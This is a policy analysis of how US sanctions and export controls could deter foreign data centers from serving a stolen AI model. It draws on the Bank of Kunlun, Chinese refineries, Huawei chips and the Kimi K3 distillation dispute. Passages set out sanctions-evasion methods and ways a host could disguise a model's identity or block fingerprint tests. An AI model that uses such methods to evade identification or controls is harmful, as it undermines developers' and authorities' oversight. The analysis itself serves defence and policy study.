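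The best evidence that sanctions contributed to concern about relying on American technology companies comes from the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but it did not dispute that Khan's account had been disconnected. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German-backed open-source package. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that some European banks had refused him service. He asked the EU to use its blocking statute.

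Sanctions are only one reason for these plans. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data from the company. This risk comes from US laws on access to data and would exist without sanctions. European politicians also want to support local companies, and trade disputes with the Trump administration have made dependence on American suppliers look riskier.

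In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services for EU institutions. The selection criteria include how exposed a provider is to foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. The Commission also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act and a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Microsoft responded to the debate over cloud sovereignty by promising to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. That promise would not help a customer on the SDN List, whom Microsoft may not serve without a license.

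A European cloud company could keep serving a customer that US companies had to drop, if its bank accepted the risk. But it would still run AI models mostly on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to the EAR even in a Frankfurt data center. Replacing those chips would take Europe much longer than changing cloud providers, so BIS would keep most of its influence over a European host even after OFAC had lost some.

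## Why secondary sanctions fail against insulated actors

Allseas stopped laying pipe within hours of a US threat, but Bank of Kunlun went on serving Iran for six years after the Treasury closed its US accounts. Independent Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil after OFAC listed several of them. Companies like Kunlun and these refineries are insulated, meaning they have little in the United States to lose.

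### The deterrence condition

Any foreign company can weigh a trade the way a bank weighs its Iranian clients against its dollar business. It has a financial reason to give up the trade when

**p × V > G**

Here p is the chance that US agencies will sanction the company in a given year if it continues the trade, V is the value of the US access it would then lose, and G is its yearly profit from the trade. The break-even chance is G/V, so the company should stop if it thinks p is higher.

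The figures below are invented.

| Company | Yearly profit from the trade (G) | Loss if sanctioned (V) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $20 million | $20 billion | 0.1% |
| Small bank kept for sanctioned business | $50 million | $10 million | 500% |
| Malaysian host that depends on US chips | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |

Each bank's loss is five years of its dollar income. A break-even chance above 100 percent means the small bank would keep its sanctioned clients even if it were certain to lose its US accounts. The host earns $10 million a year from lawful customers and would lose about four years of that income if it could not repair or replace its chips.

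Companies have to guess p, their risk of being sanctioned. Kunlun and Elaf were the only banks to lose their US accounts over Iran by the end of 2020, which works out to a yearly risk of about 0.002 percent across the roughly 11,000 institutions that use SWIFT. This average greatly understates the risk to a bank that openly kept dealing with listed Iranian banks, because most of those institutions had stopped or had never started.

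The formula also leaves out caution. A bank's managers may fear for their own jobs, as BNP's managers had reason to, and refuse business that would be worth the risk for shareholders. Companies can lower p by hiding the trade, or lower V by keeping it in a subsidiary with no US business.

### Bank of Kunlun after the ban

In early 2012, before the ban, Kunlun moved roughly $100 million for a single listed Iranian bank, according to the Treasury findings in *OFAC Secondary Sanctions Kunlun Bank (China) and Elaf Bank in (Iraq)*. It became much more important to Iran after the ban, and the Washington Times (2018) reported that an estimated $1.5 billion in Iranian oil trade passed through it each month.

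After the ban, the Treasury had little left to threaten Kunlun with. The bank no longer had US accounts to protect, so V was close to zero for Kunlun, but not for its owner, the state oil company CNPC.

That difference mattered in 2018, when Washington prepared to restore its oil sanctions. Kunlun quietly suspended euro payments from Iran in late August and told clients that it would refuse yuan payments from November 1, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *China’s Bank of Kunlun to Stop Receiving Iran Payments* (2018). Kunlun stopped the yuan payments even though they involved no American transaction that US officials could penalize.

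Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline* reports that the pause held up about $2 billion of payments. When Kunlun reopened in December, it accepted payments only for "humanitarian and non-sanctioned goods and services", according to its notice, quoted by the Financial Tribune. Iran's car, steel, shipping and petrochemical companies lost their main payment channel. Pedram Soltani, a senior official of Iran's chamber of commerce, thought CNPC was protecting its interests in the US market. This was a guess about a decision made in Beijing, but the formula supports it. If CNPC had $2 billion at risk, the small bank's break-even chance in the table would fall from 500 percent to about 2.5 percent.

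Kunlun seems to have stayed cautious. Letters published by WikIran, a site that releases leaked Iranian documents, show the bank refusing to release about 29 million yuan to an Iranian bank. In March 2024 Kunlun told clients that it would stop processing payments from Russia, according to Charter97's *Even Chinese Bank Created To Work With Iran Refuses Russian Money*. The ban failed for six years, but Kunlun retreated once its owner had reason to worry, so it is a poor example of permanent immunity.

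### Refineries that buy Iranian oil

China's teapot refineries mostly sell fuel at home, while large state oil companies have foreign operations and dollar debts to protect. Rosenberg (2026), in *How China secretly funds Tehran*, calls this difference critical to the durability of the Iranian oil trade. He cites a US congressional commission's estimate that Iranian oil sold in China at a discount of about $8 to $10 a barrel in 2025. A refinery that bought 50,000 barrels a day at $9 off would save about $164 million a year. Even if an OFAC listing were certain, stopping would be worthwhile only if the listing would cost the refinery more than that.

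Between March and October 2025, OFAC listed four of these refineries, with a combined capacity of nearly 32 million tonnes a year, or more than 600,000 barrels a day. Yet S&P Global (2026) found that independent refineries imported 1.49 million barrels a day of Iranian crude in the first quarter of 2026, 3 percent more than a year earlier. That figure covers the whole sector, so it does not show whether the four listed refineries kept buying or others took their place, but Iran's sales to the sector did not fall. Traffic at Shandong's ports also returned to normal after OFAC listed three port companies there.

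In April 2026 OFAC listed a much larger buyer, Hengli's refinery in Dalian, which can process 400,000 barrels a day. OFAC alleged that the refinery had received more than five million barrels of Iranian crude since 2023, Asia Times reports. That is less than two weeks of its capacity, so Hengli did not depend on Iranian oil the way some smaller refineries do. The company denied trading with Iran and told investors it had no assets or business in the United States, but its shares still fell by the daily limit, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Hengli Sinks by Limit Despite Denying US’ Allegations*. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Hengli had more than three months of crude in reserve and was settling in yuan.

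Investors had reason to worry because Hengli's Chinese lenders had dollar business to protect, even if Hengli did not, and China's bank regulator reportedly asked them to pause new loans. The smaller refineries are not perfectly insulated either. OFAC told banks in *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026) that teapots had made dollar payments through the US financial system and acquired American technology.

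A US naval blockade cut Iranian oil exports to China after sanctions listings had failed to. Arab News' *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* puts those exports at about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025. By September 2026 the blockade had reduced them to about a third of that, and they have since almost stopped. The refineries turned to discounted Iraqi crude. In November the Treasury claimed that no Iranian oil had been loaded since Operation Economic Outcast began, according to UA.News' *US imposes sanctions on Iranian oil traders*. That may be true, but the blockade is the likelier cause, because it had resumed in mid-July, more than a month before the operation.

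### State ownership

A state owner can protect a company from sanctions or expose it to them. The Russian government was willing to absorb the losses of the ships that finished Nord Stream 2. But CNPC had its own foreign business at risk, and its bank complied with the sanctions. China's other major companies also still comply with US sanctions, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

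Government support matters more than ownership. The World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2018) attributes the success of the earlier Iran sanctions partly to foreign governments, which "gave their companies no cover". Many of those governments later banned the same trade themselves. By contrast, S&P Global reports that since April 2025 Beijing has helped sanctioned companies get shipping approvals and resolve problems with suppliers. The refineries that benefit are mostly private.

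### Yuan payments and CIPS

Paying for oil in yuan keeps New York banks out of the transaction, but the Chinese bank that handles the payment can still face secondary sanctions. Refiners told S&P Global that payments for Iranian oil therefore usually go through small local banks that have no dollar business and charge high fees.

Trading partners can also move less money by netting, which means setting debts against each other and paying only the difference. If Chinese buyers owe Iran $1 billion for oil and Iran owes Chinese builders $900 million, a payment of $100 million settles both debts. Press reports in October 2025, citing Western officials, described a similar arrangement in which up to $8.4 billion of Iran's oil money paid for Chinese construction in Iran in 2024. But Iran can spend the money only on what Chinese companies sell.

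China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) clears and settles international payments in yuan. China Daily (2026) reports that it handled 180.2 trillion yuan ($26.4 trillion) in 2025, about 3 percent more than in 2024. FXC Intelligence (2026) puts the daily average at 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, after the war with Iran began, and 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) in May. The May figure is about one-sixteenth of what CHIPS, the dollar counterpart in New York, handled each day at the time of the BNP case.

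CIPS had 194 direct participants and 1,597 indirect ones at the end of March, and it still relies on SWIFT to carry messages for a large share of its payments. The yuan accounts for less than 3 percent of payments over SWIFT, compared with 51 percent for the dollar. That share understates the yuan's use because some yuan payments don't go through SWIFT, but CIPS is still not a general replacement for the dollar.

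CIPS can easily handle the payments for Iran's oil. At $60 a barrel, 1.4 million barrels a day cost $84 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of what CIPS handled on an average day in May. The constraint is the banks that use it, since the larger ones also have accounts in New York.

A newer channel, mBridge, lets participants pay each other directly in digital versions of their own currencies. China Daily put mBridge's total transactions at almost 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025, an amount CIPS handles in a day.

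### Replaceable companies

A shell company has no factory or staff, so a sanctions listing costs its owners little more than the fee to register another. In August 2026 the Treasury listed dozens of companies and people, many of them in China and Hong Kong, over trade with Iran. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that they "exist in a universe of tens of thousands". Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions* reports his argument that officials cannot list companies as fast as their owners can replace them. The hosting company Aeza had similarly replaced its internet addresses.

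Shell companies still need banks, which are harder to replace than the companies themselves. The Treasury estimated that Banque Misr's Emirati operation processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that may have been Iranian fronts, according to The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Targets Iran’s Access to UAE Banking Under Operation Economic Outcast*. That averages about $17 million per company. Sanctioning one company would have interrupted a small part of this money, whereas cutting off the bank would force all 103 to find another at once.

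### What the research finds

Secondary sanctions change the behavior of most companies. After the United States restored them on Iran in 2018, exports to Iran from 27 countries fell by an average of 75 percent from their 2017 levels. The estimate uses monthly figures that 70 countries reported between 2015 and 2019. Iran's currency also collapsed in that period, which would have reduced its imports anyway, but comparing countries should remove some of that effect. Blocking statutes and special payment companies are unlikely to help, according to the same research, because a government's threat to punish its own companies is less credible than the American threat.

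Trade data from 1995 to 2019 also offer little evidence that China and Russia routinely undo US sanctions. On average, sanctioned countries' trade with China fell even more than their trade with the United States. But the data cover US trade sanctions in general, and end before Iran's oil sales to teapot refineries recovered and the West imposed its 2022 sanctions on Russia.

In *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, Hilgenstock (2025) calls such measures "highly effective" at enforcing the Russia sanctions in other countries, particularly against oil tankers and shipments of controlled goods. Writing for the Kyiv School of Economics, he argues that Europe should adopt them and warns that only the United States now uses them aggressively.

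*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) is less optimistic. It models sanctions with a third player, a large country that has not joined them and can bargain with the target. India was in this position after 2022, when it bought far more Russian crude than before the war, at a discount. A bystander that large gains from the sanctions because they lower the price it pays.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Large, exposed companies account for most trade, so an average can fall by 75 percent while a small group of insulated buyers keeps buying. That group matters most when it can handle everything the target needs to sell. A few dozen refineries could absorb Iran's oil, but no comparable group of ships could have laid all of Nord Stream 2 at a reasonable speed. Secondary sanctions may also become less effective over time, because countries that expect more of them can spread their trade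 across more partners and so have less to lose from each later threat.

### Chips from outside the United States

Huawei offers data centers the main alternative to American-designed chips. In June 2026 its regional cloud chief said it was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It has also explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

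Few of those chips are available abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and supplied only limited volumes to some other countries. Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. The developer DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia.

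The 950DT is also slower than Nvidia's H200, though the gap is smaller for running a model than for training one. Tom's Hardware gives it 144 gigabytes of memory against the H200's 141, so eight of either chip could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Its memory speed is 4 terabytes a second, against 4.8 for the H200. Its calculating speed is a quarter of the H200's on the same figures, or about half when converted to TPP. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can write an answer, so the 950DT's slower calculation matters most when it reads long prompts or trains models.

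Huawei also serves foreign customers by keeping its chips in China and selling access to them. A 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of Ascend 950DT chips built for overseas customers opened on China's southern coast in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on November 30. A customer of such a cluster does not need a third-country host, so Washington would have to pressure Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019.

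For the Malaysian host in the table, a dependable supply of Ascend chips would reduce V. If it could replace its American hardware at higher cost and lose $15 million instead of $40 million, its break-even chance would rise from 12.5 percent to 33 percent, and a threat that once deterred it might no longer work. At present it could not count on getting the chips. Using them may not free it from US export controls either, since BIS already presumes that Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips are subject to the EAR and would probably presume the same of the 950.

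### The costs that remain

Defenders of secondary sanctions reply that sanctions can be useful without stopping a trade completely. Iran's losses support this argument. At $9 a barrel, the discount on 1.4 million barrels a day cost Iran about $4.6 billion a year. Iran also paid bank fees and middlemen, and in 2018 its importers waited weeks for Kunlun to reopen. Because the sanctions were partly meant to reduce Iran's income, each of these effects counts as a success even though the oil kept moving.

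However, the discount goes to the buyer. It increases G in the formula, so the pressure that costs Iran money also gives the insulated refineries more reason to stay in the trade. When sanctions drive away cautious customers, the remaining buyers face less competition and get a better price.

The discount can also disappear. In May 2026, with the war restricting supply, sellers offered Iranian Light delivered to Shandong at roughly $3 a barrel above the July price of Brent crude, the international benchmark. Sanctions were costing Iran less even as Washington imposed more of them.

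Partial pressure is less useful when the aim is to deny something altogether. A buyer of Iranian oil pays the extra cost of sanctions on every cargo, and each delay postpones Iran's income, but a host needs to obtain a model's weights only once. Higher bank fees or slower deliveries of new chips would reduce the host's profit, but it could keep serving customers with the weights and hardware it already had.

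## Could these tools stop a foreign data center from serving a stolen model?

US officials can find a legal ground for acting against almost any host of a stolen model. They also have to identify the host, prove which model it runs and act before the file spreads. Even then, the host will stop only if the penalty costs it more than it earns from the model.

### Listing a host in Southeast Asia

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken an export rule. BIS could therefore list a host for running a stolen model, even though storing the file often does not violate the EAR.

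BIS can list a company without proving that it diverted chips, as the Megaspeed case shows. On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to list Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would become involved in diverting advanced chips but did not claim that any diversion had occurred. The companies now need licenses for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the applications. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing. The Chinese technology group Alibaba owns another of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* quotes Alibaba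 calling the listing "erroneous" and promising to fight it by every legal means.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would do much. He noted that BIS had not added footnote 4, which would have brought more foreign-made goods under the EAR, and that TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that the advanced computing FDPR already covers powerful chips wherever they are made. That is correct for AI chips, but McGuire's point holds for less powerful chips and ordinary foreign-made equipment. If BIS listed a Malaysian host on the same terms, the host would struggle to expand but could keep running the model on the chips it had.

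### Four hosts

| Host | Connection to US law | Measures available | What officials must show | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian data center renting servers to a Chinese client | Nvidia chips, dollar accounts, US-origin file | Chip license rule, Entity List, SDN List | Who the client is and how much computing power it uses, or that it stole the model | Drops the client |
| The same data center running the model for local customers | Nvidia chips, US-origin file | Entity List, SDN List | That the model is the stolen one and, for the trade-secret ground, that the host knew | Denies it, or reopens under another name |
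| State-backed cloud in a friendly country | Nvidia chips, dollar accounts, American suppliers | The same lists, and BIS approvals for new chips | Enough to persuade the host's government | Removes the model quietly |
| Host with Chinese chips and yuan payments | US-origin file, BIS's claim over Huawei chips | SDN List, secondary sanctions on its bank | That the model is the stolen one, and which bank handles the money | Keeps serving |

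**The Malaysian data center with a Chinese client** has the most connections to the United States. But the November chip rule is of limited help, because a client that rents 40 of the center's 100 servers stays below both of BIS's limits. The client can also lawfully pay its rent in dollars until OFAC lists it. After that, the host would risk a penalty for each payment through New York and its own listing for material support.

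Under the figures used earlier, a Malaysian host has a financial reason to stop once it puts the yearly chance of sanctions above 12.5 percent. A phone call from US officials might convince it. But the client probably has another copy of the model and could rent servers elsewhere under a new name.

**The same data center serving its own customers** is harder to deter. The November rule does not cover this service, and the customers can pay in ringgit. The stolen model may also be the host's best product. If the model brought in $30 million a year instead of $5 million, the break-even chance would rise from 12.5 to 75 percent, and the host might reasonably gamble that Washington would not act.

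After a listing, the host's lawful customers could still leave, and its lenders might demand repayment. Malaysian police could do more, because they could switch off the servers, but they would need evidence of an offense under Malaysian law, which an American listing doesn't supply.

**A state-backed cloud in a friendly country**, such as one owned by the Emirati government, may have BIS preapproval to receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment. If BIS withdrew that approval, it would put the country's AI plans at risk as well as the company's profit. The government would therefore probably order the model's removal if Washington asked privately and showed convincing evidence, particularly if a tenant had loaded the model without the company's knowledge.

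Washington would have less influence if the friendly government wanted the model for itself. Its intelligence service could run the model on a closed network, where no outside investigator could test it. Prosecutors could still charge the cloud company, but its government might bargain for a settlement, as Turkey did for Halkbank.

**A host with Chinese chips and yuan payments** would lose almost nothing it uses. OFAC could sanction the company and threaten its bank, but a small Chinese bank without dollar business could keep handling the payments. The shortage of Huawei chips currently limits such a host more than US law does. That could change as other Chinese companies make more of their own chips. Alibaba is already looking to its in-house chips to soften the effect of US limits on remote access.

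### Proving which model is running

A listing requires less proof than a criminal trial, but officials still need to know which company to list. They also have to persuade banks, suppliers and foreign governments that may not trust a secret American assessment. If the host sells public access to the model, investigators can buy an account and query it.

Asking the model its name is the weakest test. A host can instruct the model to use another name, and a model trained on another model's answers can give that model's name instead of its own.

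Statistical tests can identify a model by comparing many of its answers with those of known models. LLMmap, a tool that Dario Pasquini and two colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, identified 42 model versions, some of them closely related, with more than 95 percent accuracy after as few as eight questions. But it was choosing from a list of known models. A stolen copy that the thief had kept training would be harder to identify.

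In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena used more than 600 models to test whether they could tell that one model descended from another by comparing only their answers. Of the models their test identified as descendants, 90 to 95 percent were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. The models tested had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The error rates for a deliberately altered frontier model could be much higher.

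A failed match also doesn't prove that a host isn't serving the stolen model. In work presented in 2025, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Hosts often change a model's settings or compress it to save memory, so even a lawful copy may not behave exactly like the original.

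False alarms matter most when investigators search widely. Suppose they check 1,000 hosted models, one of which is stolen, with a test that wrongly flags 1 in 100 models that aren't stolen. They should expect about ten false matches along with the real one. The test is much more useful if investigators already suspect a particular host because of intrusion records or a payment trail.

Developers can prepare better evidence before a theft by training the model to give a secret, arbitrary answer to a strange question that no ordinary user would ask. If another model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving that answer by accident, two independent matches would have a 1 in 100 million chance. A 2025 project led by Anshul Nasery placed 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, in a small Google model without reducing its general ability. Having many fingerprints is useful because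 a host can block any secret question it learns.

Planted fingerprints also help distinguish theft from distillation. A distilled model is trained on the original's answers, so it would be unlikely to learn a secret answer that was not among them. But further training can remove some fingerprints, and a developer cannot add them to a copy that has already been stolen.

The best proof that a host is serving a copied model is the weight file itself. If police seized the host's servers, the developer could compare the weights on them with its own, number by number. An untouched copy would match exactly, and light retraining would leave most numbers close to their original values. Two models trained separately would not match this way.

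Officials can also use the evidence to prove knowledge. If the developer sends the host its test results and the host keeps selling access, the host cannot easily claim it thought the model was legitimate. But sending the results would warn the host and give it time to alter the model or move the file, so officials might prefer to ask the local police to act first.

### How quickly the file moves

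A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and a little over two hours at a tenth of that speed. US agencies have taken far longer to act against companies connected to stolen secrets or suspected chip diversion.

| Case | Start | US action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI secrets | Engineer resigned in December 2023 after copying them | Sanctions on his company in October 2026 | 34 months |
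| Megaspeed | Investigation opened in 2024 | Entity List in November 2026 | About two years |
| Aeza's replacement companies | Appeared in July 2025 | SDN List in November 2025 | More than four months |

The Google case is the closest of these to model theft. Ding Linwei, a software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which developed software to help train AI models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates, which it accused of providing seed money to Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan.

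The MiraclePlus sanctions are a better precedent for an independent host than the listing of Operation Zero's Emirati affiliate, because MiraclePlus was an outside firm that the State Department punished for allegedly supporting a company built on stolen AI secrets. A host that knowingly supplied computing power could face a similar accusation. But a host may rent a server to anyone with a payment card, so it may know less about a customer than a venture firm that reads a company's application before investing.

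Private suppliers can act faster than the government. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). That was 17 months before BIS listed Megaspeed.

The agencies can also act within a day once they have identified the company. Commerce's June letter led Anthropic to shut down two models that same night, and OFAC can list a foreign company without warning. Most of the delay comes from investigating the target and deciding whether to accept the diplomatic consequences. Neither a letter nor a listing would recover a file that a thief had already sent to a second server.

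### Kimi K3

The closest real dispute over a copied model concerns Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page on the American model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed July 27 as the release date for the weights.

On July 21 Treasury Secretary Bessent said officials would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology and could sanction their developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Güldoğan (2026) quotes Bessent's warning that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation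 "cross[es] the line into IP theft".

Distillation differs from stealing weights because it trains a new model on the original's answers. The copier still needs its own chips, engineers and training run, and the result has different weights and usually weaker abilities. The State Department wrote in an April cable, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". Someone who steals the weights gets the original system, and the developer can no longer interfere by closing accounts.

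In February Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fake accounts to draw 3.4 million exchanges from Claude. Colville reports in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Anthropic had traced request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's accusation is the most specific one of distillation, but it came months before Fable 5 was released.

Kratsios described an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Bessent claimed on television that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. These would be strong evidence if they were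 hidden patterns that American developers had planted, but his claim alone gives no way to check.

Outside researchers could question K3, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that it often identified itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when testers wrote the opening of K3's reply, the model also produced dated version names that real Claude models never use for themselves. One was a name for Claude Opus 4.5 with a November 2025 date.

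Greenblatt's result is good evidence that K3 learned from Claude's answers, but not that Moonshot stole them or used Fable 5. Colville reports that Greenblatt's tests pointed to an older Claude model. Moonshot could also have obtained Claude's answers without querying Claude, because other people publish collections of them, including some sold as Fable 5 outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

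Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusations when it released the weights, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry pointed to the very short interval between the releases of the American and Chinese models and claimed that US companies had distilled Chinese models too. In the same statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry threatened "all measures necessary" in response to sanctions. The timing argument has some force, because Fable 5 was available for only part of the five weeks before K3 appeared.

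### The release, and what followed

*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as planned. Hugging Face hosted the file, which takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Running the model is harder than downloading it, since even two of the eight-chip servers described earlier would have only about 2.2 terabytes of memory for the model and its users' conversations. Moonshot's license let other companies sell access, and Digital Trends expected cloud providers and large companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Moonshot itself had paused new registrations within days of the launch because it lacked computing capacity.

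On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Moonshot in an advisory about industrial-scale distillation. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing again threatened countermeasures. Moonshot kept publishing models, and in November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). By early December neither BIS nor OFAC had announced a listing of Moonshot.

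An Entity List entry before July 27 would not have stopped the release. The list restricts what other companies send to Moonshot, and Moonshot was giving its model away. An OFAC listing would have put more pressure on Hugging Face, an American company, although the exemption for informational materials might have covered the file. Neither measure would have removed copies users had already downloaded.

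Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026). This gave the government a simpler legal argument, because BIS could act on the chip allegation without proving anything about distillation. If the allegation is true, a data center outside China gave Moonshot the computing power that export rules were meant to deny it.

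Trade diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. By June 2026, a US interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American companies also had an interest in K3. A letter opposing sweeping limits on downloadable models went from 25 corporate supporters to 50 within a day, with OpenAI and Google among them.

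Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. This gave officials another reason to wait. They would probably react more strongly to a foreign host running an exact copy of a more dangerous model, and few American companies would defend that host. The K3 episode is therefore only moderate evidence that Washington would hesitate in a case of weight theft.

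In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should sanction industrial-scale fraud by Chinese laboratories, but not distillation itself. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and American laboratories use the technique themselves. He expects a crackdown on fraud to slow Chinese developers without stopping them. The same distinction applies to hosts. A company that runs a distilled open-weight model may have no reason to suspect fraud, but one that runs a closed American model without the developer's permission has good reason to.

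### Large services and private use

The tools would probably work best against a host trying to serve millions of people. If one server supports about 8,000 users, as in the earlier example, a service with ten million users needs 1,250 servers, or 10,000 H200 chips. If the model does long hidden reasoning, that could rise to 100,000 chips. A host that large needs a building, a major power connection, lenders and a steady supply of replacement parts. It would be easy to find, and most of the companies it depended on would have American business to protect.

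Keeping a stolen model out of large data centers would reduce the harm even if a few copies survived, because any criminal with a payment card could use a public service, while only the thief's associates could use a private copy. The developer would also lose fewer customers, which is another good reason to threaten hosts.

Governments can't stop a model file at the border, but they can restrict how many chips a host obtains, because chips are physical goods. Semafor's technology editor made the opposing argument during the K3 dispute, saying that you "can't stop software at the border" and that hardening one's own defenses is better protection. That argument is strongest when the user needs very few chips.

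One server producing 2,000 tokens a second would generate about 173 million tokens a day. A hacking team of 100 people would have about 1.7 million tokens per person per day, enough to keep the model working on many tasks at once. The team would need no public website or paying customers, and it would not need a third-country host if it could find one suitable server in its own country.

Governments that steal a model for military or intelligence work are therefore the hardest to stop. Sanctions might keep them from selling access to the model, but these governments may never have planned to sell it. Against this kind of theft, the developer's network security matters far more than a foreign host's fear of losing its chips.
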